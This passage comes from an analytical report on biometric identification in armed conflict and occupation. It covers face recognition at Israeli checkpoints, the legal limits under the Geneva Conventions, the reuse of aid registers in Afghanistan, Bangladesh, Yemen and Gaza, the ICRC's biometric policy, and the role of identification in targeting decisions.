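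Press summaries disagree about whether the project went beyond preparation. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* states that the technology compared checkpoint photographs with military databases and flagged suspected militants. The Jerusalem Post also names Rekognition as the tool for finding both hostages and suspects early in the war. Truzman (2026), writing for HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitoring group, notes in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool* that The Guardian tied Rekognition to the hostages but attributed the search for suspects only to "facial recognition technology". BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, which summarises the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reports that it remains unclear whether the system ever became operational.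 The evidence supports the conclusion that the army prepared to search Palestinian faces with Rekognition, but does not show that any arrests resulted.

Truzman is also right that the known misidentifications in Gaza came from the programme that used Corsight and Google Photos, so they are not evidence about Amazon's software. His main complaint is that The Guardian built its report around a tool without explaining how it worked. He also points out that The Guardian did not report whether the army treated a match as a lead to verify or as sufficient grounds for detention. According to Bureau of AI, the documents show neither the threshold nor any human review.

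Amazon now recommends a threshold of at least 99 per cent for public safety work, up from 95 per cent in 2018, with a person checking each result. This protects people only if customers follow it, and Amazon cannot tell whether they do if it cannot see their work. The threshold is important with a gallery this large because a search of 3.5 million photographs would wrongly match about one stranger in 30 at the false match rate in the London street test. Truzman describes using Rekognition himself to help identify three of the October attackers, but he was working as an investigator, without a queue of people waiting for his decision.

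### The security case

Fighters without uniforms use the same roads as civilians, and an army that cannot tell them apart has to treat all travellers as possible attackers. After a wave of stabbings and alleged stabbings in 2015, Israel closed most of H2 to Palestinians who did not live there. Defenders of face recognition can argue that an army that can recognise individuals has less reason to close roads to a whole town. The Israeli army says the cameras in Hebron let soldiers respond to incidents faster and at lower cost.

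The alternatives to a scan can be worse for the person who is stopped. Under the telephone system, Palestinians often waited a long time. In testimony published by Breaking the Silence, soldiers near the Gush Etzion junction had no Blue Wolf phone to identify Palestinians with, so they pointed their weapons at them and threatened them. Amnesty cites this as proof that Palestinians face either surveillance or the threat of violence. A defender of scanning could cite the same incident to show that scans make encounters safer. Both have a point, because a phone might well have calmed the soldiers, but the Palestinians' safety should not have depended on one.

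The need to find attackers justifies a list of suspects and some means of checking travellers against it. It does not explain a competition to add new names, because an army concerned only with security might still want to enrol everyone but would not want the false records that a competition produces. It also does not explain why people who match no suspect should remain in the file. Soldiers could control entry to a closed district by comparing a resident's face with the photograph on the card she already carries, which needs no central gallery. That check would miss a wanted man with a well-forged card, and defenders of a central gallery could fairly reply that he is the kind of person the checks are meant to find.

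Amnesty International accepts that some Israeli restrictions may have had legitimate security aims, but argues that Israel has applied them in a grossly disproportionate and discriminatory way. It concludes that they are really driven by a system of domination amounting to apartheid, a charge that Israel rejects. People can judge the checkpoints without agreeing about motives. The army could count how many wanted people the cameras found that soldiers would have missed, and how many innocent people were stopped or turned back. Outsiders could use those numbers to compare the benefit with the harm.

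### Ukrainian checkpoints and Russian filtration

Ukraine also searches faces at checkpoints, but on its own territory and largely among its own citizens. Its officials used Clearview and had to enter a case number and reason for each search, which an inspector could later review. A turnstile that photographs everyone leaves no such record, because nobody decides to search any particular person. But a Ukrainian driver who resembles a suspect may find a wrong match just as difficult to dispute at the roadside as someone misidentified at a turnstile would.

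In occupied parts of Ukraine, Russian forces screen civilians in a process known as filtration. *Biometric Surveillance and the Law of Occupation* (Lillieroth Charalambous, 2026), a master's thesis at Lund University, treats Ukraine and Palestine as two cases of prolonged occupation and examines checkpoints, detention and public spaces in both. Russia claims to have annexed much of the territory it occupies, but under Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, annexation does not deprive the inhabitants of their protection. The same rules therefore bind a Russian soldier at a filtration point and an Israeli soldier in Hebron. A Ukrainian at a Ukrainian checkpoint is in the hands of her own state, so she is not a protected person under the Convention and has to rely on Ukrainian law and human rights law.

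### What the Fourth Geneva Convention allows

Article 27 of the Convention entitles protected persons to respect for their persons and their honour in all circumstances. It also lets a party to the conflict take control and security measures made necessary by the war. Israel has long argued that the Convention does not formally apply to the West Bank, a position the International Court of Justice rejected in 2004.

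The law of occupation has contained this tension from the start. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, required soldiers to protect the private relations of inoffensive citizens except in special circumstances. Union forces nevertheless searched houses, intercepted letters and made civilians carry travel passes, as Lillieroth Charalambous recounts. The ICRC's 1958 commentary on the Fourth Convention lists registering with the police and carrying identity cards among the milder measures that Article 27 permits. An occupier can reasonably argue that, at the moment of the check, a face scan is the modern form of an identity card. But an army can search a stored face template years later, from a distance and without the person's knowledge, which it cannot do with a card in someone's pocket.

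Lawyers have not agreed on what this means for compulsory enrolment. Alison Mitchell argues that IHL does not seem to prohibit face recognition directly, while Zwanenburg and Emily Crawford think that specific rules may restrict or forbid collecting biometrics from certain categories of protected persons. Andersin cites all three, along with Omar Yousef Shehabi's work on biometric collection in the occupied Palestinian territory, and goes further than they do.

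Her main argument starts from Article 31, which forbids "physical or moral coercion" against protected persons, in particular to obtain information. If a face template is information, forcing people to be scanned may be prohibited coercion. The ICRC's commentary applies the ban whether the pressure is "direct or indirect, obvious or hidden", and soldiers in Gaza reportedly used gunfire to make people move through the checkpoints. The Convention does allow some coercion in a necessary evacuation, but Andersin argues that the army cannot rely on this exception because the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and UN experts considered the evacuation order of 13 October 2023 unlawful.

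The argument may apply too broadly, because every checkpoint compels people to stop and say who they are. If that alone were coercion to obtain information, Article 31 would forbid the identity checks that Article 27 seems to allow. A face is also visible to anyone, whereas the drafters were mainly concerned with soldiers forcing people to talk. Andersin's case is much stronger where soldiers fire weapons to drive people towards the cameras, because that threat goes far beyond an ordinary demand for papers.

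Article 31 applies most clearly to an earlier stage in Gaza, when the army had Palestinian prisoners identify people in its pictures. A prisoner who names a neighbour gives the kind of information the article covers, and the ban expressly includes information from third parties. If interrogators forced the prisoners to help, they broke the rule, whatever the legal status of a face template. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the prisoners had a choice.

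Andersin also argues that the duty to respect the person should be read to include data protection. She points to the ICRC's 2020 commentary on the Third Convention, which warns that surveillance technology "potentially" affects the same right for prisoners of war. This gives her view some support, but the warning is tentative and concerns prisoners. In 2021, Zwanenburg found little sign that lawyers read this duty as a limit on enrolment. Andersin's interpretation is plausible, but states have not accepted it so far.

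The word "necessary" in Article 27 gives critics a stronger argument, because it requires the occupier to connect each measure with a need arising from the war. A watchlist of suspected attackers easily meets that test, but prizes for photographing the most residents do not, and neither does photographing children outside their home when nobody suspects the family of anything. Article 27 also forbids adverse distinctions based on race or religion, but only among protected persons. Israeli settlers are nationals of the occupying power and therefore not protected persons, so a complaint that Palestinians go through the cameras while settlers use other roads must rely mainly on human rights law.

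### Privacy under occupation and in active fighting

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. In 2004, the International Court of Justice rejected Israel's argument that the Covenant does not bind it in the occupied territories. A state may suspend the right to privacy in a public emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

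Lillieroth Charalambous proposes a four-part test for whether surveillance in occupied territory respects privacy: legality, a legitimate purpose, necessity and proportionality. She draws on European human rights and data protection law, some of which binds neither Israel nor Russia, as a guide to principles that may be becoming customary international law. She finds that gaps persist, but that the law of war, human rights law and data protection law tend to converge on a right to biometric privacy.

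Screening at Checkpoint 56 would probably meet the requirement of a legitimate purpose, because it aims to prevent attacks. It would do badly on the legality requirement if the public cannot find any rule saying whom the army may enrol and how long it may keep the data. Necessity and proportionality depend partly on whether something less intrusive would work, and an obvious alternative is comparing each person's face with their ID card. The length of the occupation also counts against the army, which has had decades to design a less intrusive system.

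Amnesty regards any one-to-many face recognition as mass surveillance that no safeguards could make lawful, and wants a complete ban. Courts have not gone that far. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia violated a peaceful protester's right to privacy by using face recognition against him in Moscow, but it did not rule out the technology for fighting serious crime.

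During active fighting, a state can argue that it does not control an area and so owes people there no human rights duties. In 2024 the International Court of Justice said that Israel's obligations in Gaza after its 2005 withdrawal matched its degree of control. A state may still have room to dispute its control of a street under shellfire, but it has much less room at a checkpoint, where its soldiers decide whether a person may move. The European Court of Human Rights similarly held in *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014) that the Netherlands had jurisdiction over people passing through a checkpoint in Iraq that its troops commanded. That case concerned a fatal shooting at the checkpoint, not privacy, and Israel is not a party to the European Convention, so the ruling is only persuasive authority.

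The right demands less during fighting. Soldiers who expect an ambush can reasonably scan faces without the notices and appeal procedures that police would need in peacetime. The risk of ambush justifies the scan and perhaps a few days of storage, but an army needs a separate justification to keep a displaced family's pictures after the family has reached the south and matched no suspect.

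## Registration for aid and the reuse of stored data

An army could build a gallery of faces from aid agencies' registers instead of photographing people at a turnstile. Hungry and displaced people come forward on their own to register for aid, and they give more detail than a soldier could collect in a queue. A register's usefulness to an army depends on what data it holds and who can access it.

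### What a registration leaves behind

Many people who flee a war have no papers. Some agencies use biometrics to recognise them and to stop anyone registering twice, according to *Reflecting on the International Committee of the Red Cross's Biometric Policy* (Hayes and Marelli, 2023). Marelli headed the ICRC's data protection office, and Hayes advised it. Banks that pay out cash aid have to verify their account holders, and donors increasingly want to trace their money to the final recipient. Most agencies have no formal mandate to give anyone an identity, so they adopted biometrics mainly to be more efficient and accountable.

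The scan takes seconds, but the agency may then hold a template, the photograph or fingerprint image behind it, and a file with the person's name, home village and relatives. A machine can use the template to find the person again. The photograph can remain useful even when the template no longer is, because a new owner with different software can compute a new template from it. Someone searching for the person can start in the home village and question the relatives if the person has gone.

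People can change a leaked password but not their face. Websites protect passwords by storing only a hash, a scrambled version from which nobody can easily recover the original. This does not work for biometrics because hashes match only if the inputs are identical, and two scans of the same face never are (ICRC, 2021). Engineers have developed special encodings for biometric templates, but anyone who takes over the whole system, including its software and keys, can still search it.

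### How the data changes hands

Sometimes the organisation that collected the data gives it to someone else. The Sons of Iraq were Sunni fighters who worked with American forces. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Not the first time* (2021), when the US military had finished using the fighters, it turned their iris scans over to the Shia-led government. Many of the men had reason to distrust that government.

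Hayes and Marelli write that states have also pressed some agencies to disclose biometric data for non-humanitarian purposes, but that these requests generally stay out of public view. One public demand concerned names rather than biometrics. Israel told aid groups to register again or stop work in Gaza and the West Bank, and gave some of them seven days to hand over lists of their Palestinian staff. The medical charity MSF reported that the groups considered this unlawful and unsafe, since they had no guarantee that the lists would not put their staff at further risk. The dispute shows that agencies can face demands for their records even if they hold no biometric data.

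An outsider might instead buy the data from a contractor or steal it. Hayes and Marelli warn that states and other groups may hack aid agencies, though they give no example. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the agency may not notice the theft.

Data can also change hands when an army loses a war. The new owner may get the software, the devices and some of the trained staff along with the records.

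### The Afghan databases

The US Defense Department created its Automated Biometric Identification System, or ABIS, in 2004 to store records of people in Iraq and Afghanistan who might pose a threat. It also enrolled people who were not suspected of anything, including applicants for jobs on American bases and Afghans working on US-funded projects. A military guide told commanders to photograph everyone living in their area, scan their irises, take all ten fingerprints and note their tribe. According to the reporter Annie Jacobsen, the Pentagon aimed to enrol 80 per cent of Afghans and eventually to give the system to the Afghan government. ABIS holds records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan.

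In March 2022, Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six such systems, most of which foreign governments or institutions had paid for or helped to build.

| System | Whom it covered | What it held besides biometrics | Taliban access by March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABIS, run by the US military | Suspects, detainees, job applicants, Afghans on US-funded projects | Personal details, including the US agency a person worked for | Probably partial, through captured devices |
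| National identity card | Citizens who applied for the card | Profession, religion, ethnicity, tribe, names of father and grandfather | Not established |
| Afghan police and army biometric system | Soldiers and police | Not listed | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll | Soldiers and police | Home village, relatives, two character witnesses | Accounts conflict |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges and their families | Home address, car and number plate | Judges believed so |
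| Intelligence service payroll | Intelligence staff | Similar personal details | One unnamed ex-official said so |

In August 2021 the Taliban seized handheld scanners called HIIDE, which soldiers had used to enrol people and to search ABIS. The Intercept, which broke the story, could not establish how much of the central database the seizure had compromised. A special operations veteran told its reporters that the Taliban might lack the tools to process the data, but that Pakistan's intelligence service had them. Two US military sources later told Human Rights Watch that each scanner could also store several thousand profiles on its own drive, including which American agency a person had worked for. A captured scanner could therefore expose local people even without a connection to ABIS.

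Human Rights Watch documented reprisals against 47 former members of the security forces, whom the Taliban killed or forcibly disappeared between 15 August and 31 October 2021. The UN reported credible allegations of at least 130 killings of security personnel or their relatives. Showing that a database led the killers to any of these people is much harder, because the Taliban had lists of names and photographs at checkpoints and neighbours knew who had served in the army.

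The best evidence that the Taliban tried to use the scanners comes from a former military commander whom they detained for 12 days in November 2021. He said they scanned his irises with a HIIDE device, which he recognised from his training, and told him they would kill him if it confirmed he was military. It found no match, and they let him go. His account shows that they had a working scanner and meant to act on the result, but not which records it searched. He may not have been in those records, or the system may have failed to match him.

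The case that comes closest to a reprisal with a known biometric cause happened in Bamiyan, where Taliban officials arrested a judge who was trying to renew his passport. Colleagues in a Telegram group for judges said that his fingerprints had helped to reveal his profession, but their account is second-hand, and an official could have learned his job in some other way. Another judge, who had fled her home, asked how the Taliban had found her mother's address, which she said was only in the Supreme Court payroll. They may have taken it from the payroll, although a neighbour could have told them.

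In 2016 and 2017, before the 2021 seizure, Afghan journalists reported that Taliban insurgents were stopping buses, scanning the passengers and executing those they determined to be members of the security forces. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that it is unclear where the insurgents got the data.

Later summaries overstated the evidence. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* stated that Human Rights Watch had confirmed Taliban control of the army and police biometric systems, but Human Rights Watch said it was unknown whether the Taliban had access to them. The confusion is understandable, because the Human Rights Watch headline says that the Taliban control systems with sensitive personal information. A former government adviser also told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access to the army and police payroll a week before Kabul fell, and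 that they believed the US had taken the servers out of the country. If they were right, someone had planned for the capture of the payroll system.

Some Afghans had also prepared by hiding their professions. A former deputy commander said he was a farmer when he applied for an identity card, and five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed concealed their profession. This protects them from someone who reads only the identity card file, but biometrics can reveal the lie. The judges' fingerprints are also in the court payroll, so anyone with both files can identify them.

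### The Rohingya registration

More than 800,000 Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, have fled or been driven from Myanmar since 2016. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government started jointly registering Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. UNHCR collected fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of each family's origins and relatives abroad, and shared much of this with the government. Refugees over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services.

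According to Human Rights Watch (2021), Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names between 2018 and 2021, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar accepted about 42,000 of them. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that those from 2019 onwards used analogue data from its registration, such as images of thumbprints. The analogue format offers little protection, since anyone with a scanner can turn an image of a thumbprint into a biometric template.

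UNHCR said its staff had asked every refugee for permission to share the data with Myanmar and explained that those who refused would still get the card. Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said they had believed the registration was only for the card, for services and for a count. One of them discovered afterwards that a box on his receipt allowing the transfer was ticked "yes", although he said nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The 24th refugee had been asked, but did not think he could refuse and still get the card.

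A sample of 24 people cannot show how many of the 830,000 misunderstood, especially as 21 of the 24 were on the lists that Myanmar had approved. UNHCR could help settle the question by disclosing the number of refusals. It told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority had consented, but not how many had refused. If hardly anyone refused to have their details sent to the state they had fled, in the same months when refugees were protesting against this possibility, it would be hard to believe that most of them knew they had a choice.

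UNHCR's public statements did not help. In September 2018 one of its officers told listeners to a Rohingya radio programme that the card was not associated with repatriation, while mentioning that Bangladesh would share limited details with Myanmar. In November another official told Reuters that the exercise was not linked to repatriation. UNHCR later said that Reuters had quoted this selectively, and that its staff had always distinguished checking who was eligible from moving anyone. It also conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases. In Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group*, it responded to the criticism by saying it had clear policies to keep registration data safe.

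The main defence of sharing the data with Myanmar is humanitarian. Myanmar denies most Rohingya citizenship, and few of them have documents proving where they came from. A record of their home villages could support their right to return, which most said they wanted to do if conditions allowed. This is a good reason to create the record and keep it safe, but it does not explain why Myanmar needed it while UNHCR itself considered return unsafe. Bangladesh could have waited to send each family's details until that family asked to go home.

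UNHCR's own guidelines say it should not share information on individual cases with the country of origin. Its policy also calls for a data protection impact assessment before such transfers, but UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had done several risk assessments but not a "full-fledged" impact assessment. UNHCR said it had monitored the results and found no harm to refugees or their families, and Bangladesh had forced nobody back. However, all 21 refugees on the approved lists had gone into hiding in other camps because they feared being forced to return. One said his name was also on a Myanmar list of suspected members of a Rohingya armed group, and he was afraid that his approval was a trap. In February 2021 Myanmar's military seized power and took control of the government's files.

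### Food and biometrics in Yemen

In Yemen, by contrast, the authorities opposed an aid agency's register. In December 2018 the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) discovered that a local partner connected to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the capital, Sana'a, was diverting food aid. WFP pressed the Houthis to accept a biometric register, which it already used in areas under the internationally recognised government.

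In *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve*, El Yaakoubi and Barrington (2019) report that in early April 2019 Houthi leaders asked the World Food Programme (WFP) to stop registering people, after realising that the system bypassed their supervision. They wanted a Yemeni welfare body in Sana'a to run it, and said that WFP's control of the data violated Yemeni law. They also pointed out that WFP received money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were leading the war against them. WFP answered that it was independent of its funders and needed its own register to check whether food was reaching the hungry.

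On 20 June the World Food Programme suspended food distribution to 850,000 people in Sana'a, but continued its nutrition programmes for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing women. The agency called the suspension a last resort and said it would resume distribution as soon as the authorities agreed to an independent identification exercise and biometric registration. The two sides reached a deal in August, and Ajel reported plans to register 9 million people in Houthi areas. Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen* found that the system was still not running there eight months after the suspension began.

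Both sides had a case. An authority whose partner had been stealing food was a poor choice to run the register that would detect the theft. But a warring party has reason to fear that a list of 9 million people on its territory, with their fingerprints or irises, will reach its enemies. In Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*, Elizabeth Dickinson of the International Crisis Group said that civilians had lost out both before and after the decision.

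Biometrics would also have solved only part of the problem. A biometric register can stop someone from collecting rations under several names, but it cannot stop a gunman from taking the food afterward. The Houthis had proposed giving recipients cards and replacing food with cash, and WFP had refused. Neither side's account shows whether the cards would have contained biometrics. If they had, and nobody had kept a central copy, the cards might have met some of each side's concerns.

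### The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation

Israel's plan for Gaza in 2025 went further than WFP's, because it proposed to screen people for links to an armed group before they could receive food. Israel had blocked all food and supplies since early March, accusing Hamas of stealing them, which Hamas denied. On 2 May COGAT, the Israeli military unit that oversees movement into Gaza, presented UN officials with a plan to replace the existing aid system. According to a memo of the meeting seen by Middle East Eye, contractors at up to five hubs in the south would distribute 20-kilogram parcels from 60 trucks a day. People would receive text messages telling them to collect their parcels, and face recognition would check their identity.

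*Israel plans new control of food and supplies in Gaza* (Estrin, 2025) reported that Israel's cabinet had approved the plan, which Israel said would isolate Hamas from aid and weaken it. *Palestinians wary as US-backed aid group begins operations in Gaza* (al-Mughrabi, 2025) reported that Israeli officials described the chance to screen recipients and exclude anyone with links to Hamas as an advantage of the system. Israel was open about its intention to screen recipients, but it never published how the screening would work.

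The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), the new private organisation with American and Israeli backing that was to run the sites, described them differently. Middle East Eye's *Israel's controversial aid plan for Gaza revealed in new document* summarises GHF's planning document, which promised aid "without regard to identity, origin or affiliation". Its stated reasons were that Hamas and criminal groups had intercepted, taxed and resold aid, and that donors had lost confidence. If GHF disregarded identity, it would have no use for a face search. Global Voices' *A new aid regime for Gaza* (2025) cites reports that Israeli soldiers would do the vetting, which would reconcile the two descriptions but leave GHF's promise with little practical effect.

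The UN and its partners in Gaza refused to take part. In a joint statement, they said the plan broke humanitarian principles and appeared designed to use control over essential supplies "as a pressure tactic". The ICRC's spokesman said nobody should politicise or militarise aid. A former US official told Estrin that the Biden administration had opposed an earlier version because it manipulated aid for military gain. By refusing, the agencies gave up any influence over sites that hungry people would come to depend on, but joining would have made them part of a system that let one side in the war decide who could eat.

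#### What happened at the sites

GHF opened its first site on 26 May 2025, and few people came. Hamas had warned residents that the sites collected intelligence, and a father of seven told Reuters that he was hungry but afraid. The next day thousands came. Dawn's *Palestinians storm aid centres despite concerns over checks* (2025) describes people walking through a wired-off corridor, and later pictures showing large parts of the fence torn down. MSF's *Gaza Humanitarian Foundation aid distribution system must be dismantled* (2025) described how staff opened the fences and let thousands in at once. These accounts do not fit a system that checks each face before handing over a parcel, so the announced screening probably did not operate in that form, at least at first.

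Cameras may have been used to search the crowd instead. Two American security contractors told the Associated Press (*U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo*, 2025) that American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched live video from the sites in a shared control room, housed in a shipping container on the Israeli side of the border. One said that some cameras had face recognition, which displayed a name and age when it picked out a person of interest. He also said that the logistics company, Safe Reach Solutions, told staff to photograph anyone who looked "out of place", and that these pictures were added to the database.

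Safe Reach Solutions denied gathering intelligence and said it had never used biometrics. An Israeli security official said that the army had not developed or operated any screening systems within the sites. That statement does not cover the contractors' own systems or a control room outside Gaza, so it could be true even if the contractor's account was accurate. According to The Algemeiner (2025), GHF accused the news agency of relying on a "disgruntled former contractor" and said it was taking legal action.

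The agency could not verify the claim about face recognition, which rests on one contractor's account. It did see video streams labelled "analytics", which he said were the ones using the software, and an internal company report about circulating a card with photographs of "persons of interest" taken at the sites. The report is good evidence that the company singled out people who had come for food, which is hard to reconcile with the denial of intelligence work, but it does not show that software recognised anyone. If names did appear on the screen, somebody must already have had a gallery linking those faces to names. The contractor did not know where the data came from. The army had been building such a gallery at its checkpoints, but there is no evidence that the sites used it.

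None of these reports documents a case in which a face match at the sites led to someone being turned away, or later detained or attacked by soldiers. Shooting caused far more of the documented harm. Human Rights Watch (2025) concluded that Israeli forces at the sites routinely opened fire on starving civilians. The army said it fired only warning shots and denied deliberately shooting at innocent people.

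#### The reservation pilot

In August 2025 GHF announced a trial that would let people reserve a parcel in advance. Those who opted in would receive an identity card and could set up an online profile, while everybody else could keep collecting food as before, according to The Jewish Chronicle (2025). GHF argued that the rush for food favoured fit young men over women, children, older men and disabled people. MSF, a critic of GHF, had also reported that these groups found the sites especially hard to reach.

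Southey, a researcher in human rights law, objects in *The Cost of Aid* that the accounts were linked to personal information and photo ID, and that only people who gave their data could be sure of food. The trial was voluntary in that refusing did not formally exclude anyone. But a person who refused had to return to a crowd in which people had been shot, so few could weigh privacy calmly. GHF could have kept most of the benefit by issuing numbered tickets for particular days and setting separate hours for women or disabled people. Tickets would have made it harder to stop people from collecting more than once, but GHF's stated aim was to end the crush.

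The trial was short because GHF closed about six months after it began work, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Are armed American mercs surging into new Gaza aid sites?* Someone would still need to take responsibility for any profiles and photographs GHF collected, or delete them and document the deletion.

### Relief, starvation and Southey's three questions

The Additional Protocols of 1977 and customary law forbid starving civilians as a method of warfare. Israel has not joined the Protocols, but the customary ban still binds it. The parties to a conflict must also allow and help impartial relief to pass quickly to civilians in need. If people in occupied territory lack supplies, Article 59 of the Fourth Geneva Convention requires the occupier to agree to relief schemes.

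The customary rule on relief in Henckaerts's list is subject to the warring parties' "right of control", and Article 23 of the Fourth Convention lets a state block a consignment if it has serious reasons to fear diversion. Israel can cite both, and they support searching trucks, monitoring warehouses and probably counting who has already collected a ration. Sorting hungry people by their suspected connections is much harder to justify on these grounds. A man who eats his own ration has not diverted aid, and an army that turns him away may also leave his children hungry. The ban on starvation does not protect fighters, but "connected with Hamas" could include a clerk, a cousin or someone matched by mistake.

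Southey argues that opaque biometric conditions may arbitrarily impede relief, and that they risk breaching the ban on starvation if they predictably deter people from seeking food. A face scan that neither delays nor excludes anyone does not amount to starvation. She would require operators to show why safe distribution needs that much identification and why something less intrusive would not work. The first day in Gaza partly supports her argument, though fear of the scan was mixed with Hamas's warnings and distrust of the operator. The crowds on the second day do not show that the fear was trivial, because people who had gone without food for weeks would probably have accepted almost any condition.

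Southey judges when aid data has taken on a security role by asking whether its purpose extends beyond fair distribution to risk scores or watchlists, whether armed actors or security systems can access it, and whether it predictably changes how people are treated as possible detainees or targets. She does not object to data collection itself, since agencies have long managed queues and prevented duplicate rations.

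WFP's register in Yemen had an ordinary purpose, and the dispute was entirely about who could access the data. In Bangladesh, the purpose of registration extended to deciding who could return to Myanmar, and Myanmar, which the refugees had fled, received the data. It is uncertain whether this changed how Myanmar treated anyone, although the man on the list of suspected militants had reason to think it did. Israel's plan for Gaza fails because of its purpose, regardless of who had access to the data, since officials said they wanted to exclude people linked to Hamas. If the contractor told the truth, the sites also fail because of who had access. The judgment on the reservation pilot depends on who could open the accounts, which GHF's announcement did not make clear.

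Southey warns that if the data takes on a security role, contractors who use it for targeting may lose their protection as civilians, and donor states that knew about it may share responsibility for unlawful acts. She wants donors to ban compulsory biometrics as a condition of aid.

The answers to these questions can change after the data is collected. In 2020, Afghan judges could have said that their payroll data was meant for paying them and that their own government held it. A planner should therefore also ask who would control the register if the territory changed hands.

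### The ICRC's card

The ICRC faced the same pressure to prove that aid reached the right people. After an 18-month review, the ICRC (2019) adopted a policy under which it may give aid recipients a card that stores their biometrics, but it keeps no copy that could be captured or handed over to a government. At a distribution, a device compares the person with the card. This is verification, so it needs no gallery of stored biometrics. Recipients who change their minds can return or destroy the card.

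Hayes and Marelli explain that the review weighed the agency's interest in efficiency against the rights of the people it served. It found that efficiency did not justify a database, because agencies had long distributed aid without biometrics. The ICRC also does not usually rely on consent in emergencies, because a person who needs food has no real choice. Instead, the policy requires staff to serve anyone who objects to giving biometrics. This protects people better than a tick box, because a refusal has a practical effect even if nobody has explained the technology well.

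The ICRC processes biometrics where the work is impossible without identifying someone. It may use fingerprints, faces and DNA to identify the dead, and photographs to trace missing people. It can also compare a dead person's face with the photographs in Trace the Face, its database for families looking for relatives. It puts inked fingerprints on the emergency travel documents it issues, but does not convert the prints into machine-readable data.

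The policy requires each programme to set a retention period tied to its purpose and to delete the data when that purpose ends. A programme may renew the period if it still needs the data for a compatible humanitarian purpose, which in a missing-person case could mean keeping it for decades. The policy forbids permanent archiving except under a special agreement in which the ICRC acts as a neutral intermediary and the people concerned have consented.

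Before giving biometrics to a government, the ICRC must establish that the transfer serves someone's vital interest and that the authority needs the data to meet a humanitarian obligation. The person whose data it is must know about the transfer and not object, unless he is missing or dead. The ICRC must also assess the risks, and the recipient must promise in writing to use the data only for that purpose. By the refugees' account, most of them did not know about the Rohingya transfer, so it would have failed these conditions. The written promise is the weakest safeguard, since it would not restrain an army that overthrew the government that signed it.

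The policy also contains an exception that could reintroduce a biometric database. If another agency has to leave a dangerous area, the ICRC may temporarily take over its biometric system so that people do not lose their aid. The ICRC then has six months to assess the risks and propose how to make the system comply with the policy. This is reasonable when people would otherwise go hungry, but where the front is moving, the area could change hands within those six months.

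The main drawback of the card is that the ICRC cannot tell whether someone has registered twice. Swissinfo notes that this check, called deduplication, normally requires a searchable database. One man could enrol several times under different names and collect a ration with each card. Where food is plentiful this is a minor loss, but in Yemen, where WFP was trying to stop organised diversion during a near-famine, duplicate rations could also have led to deaths. The ICRC's choice makes most sense where a leaked register would be very dangerous and large-scale fraud is unlikely.

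Wouter Lueks and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, worked with the ICRC on a method that reveals only whether a person has registered before. According to Biometric Update (2024), it does not require collecting all the data in one database. If it works reliably in a camp, an agency like WFP could catch duplicate registrations without creating a file that either side in a war could use to find people.

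Even then the agency would still need a record of whom it helps, and someone who knows the district can find people from a list of names and villages. The policy addresses this by storing biometrics separately from personal details and limiting those details to what the programme needs. A soldier can also take the card from its owner at a roadblock, and may suspect the owner for carrying it.

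## Using identification to choose targets

A register or a checkpoint file can give an army a person's name, face, address and relatives. Before the army may attack that person, it also needs to know their legal status and whether an attack is lawful at that moment. Software that marks a face in red on a screen can merge identity, legal status and the lawfulness of an attack into one signal.

### Identity, status and the moment of attack

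A face match indicates only who a person is. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, argues that people who rely on a match must make a separate legal assessment of the person's status.

In a war between uniformed armies, a fighter's status depends on membership of the army. For armed groups, lawyers usually start from the ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities. To count as direct participation, a civilian's act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. The harm must follow directly from the act, and the act must be meant to help one side against the other. The civilian loses protection from attack while carrying out the act and travelling to and from it, and regains it afterwards. Israel's Supreme Court accepted this time limit as customary law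 in 2006.

The guidance also recognises a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role as a fighter in an armed group. An army may attack someone in that role even at home between operations. Rosenzweig and Pacholska note that critics have fiercely disputed the ICRC's distinction, and that under the now prevailing view an army may attack members of an armed group much as it would attack enemy soldiers. How the army defines a member therefore greatly affects how many people it considers itself free to kill.

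| Person in view | Status | Lawful to attack now? |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of an armed group, planning an attack | Fighter | Yes, with precautions |
| The same commander, wounded and defenceless | Fighter | No |
| A man who left the group two years ago | Civilian | No |
| A farmer who planted a bomb last month and went home | Civilian | No, on the ICRC's reading |
| A clerk in a ministry that the group runs | Civilian | No |
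| An unknown man firing a mortar at soldiers | Fighter or civilian | Yes |

A face search could correctly name all of these people if they were in the gallery, but only the active commander and the man with the mortar are lawful targets. Soldiers can see what the man with the mortar is doing without knowing his name.

### From a name on a list to a strike

An attack on a named person starts when an analyst or a program nominates him as a target. The army then searches for him with drones, cameras or phone tracking, and software may match a face on camera with a stored image of his. Somebody should verify the result before a commander decides whether to attack.

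The analyst judges a person's status when nominating him as a target, which may be months before the strike, and the match establishes his identity on the day. Verification has to cover both status and identity, along with anything that has changed since the nomination. If the drone crew treats the match as the verification, nobody reviews the nomination, and the crew may correctly identify a man who should never have been on the list.

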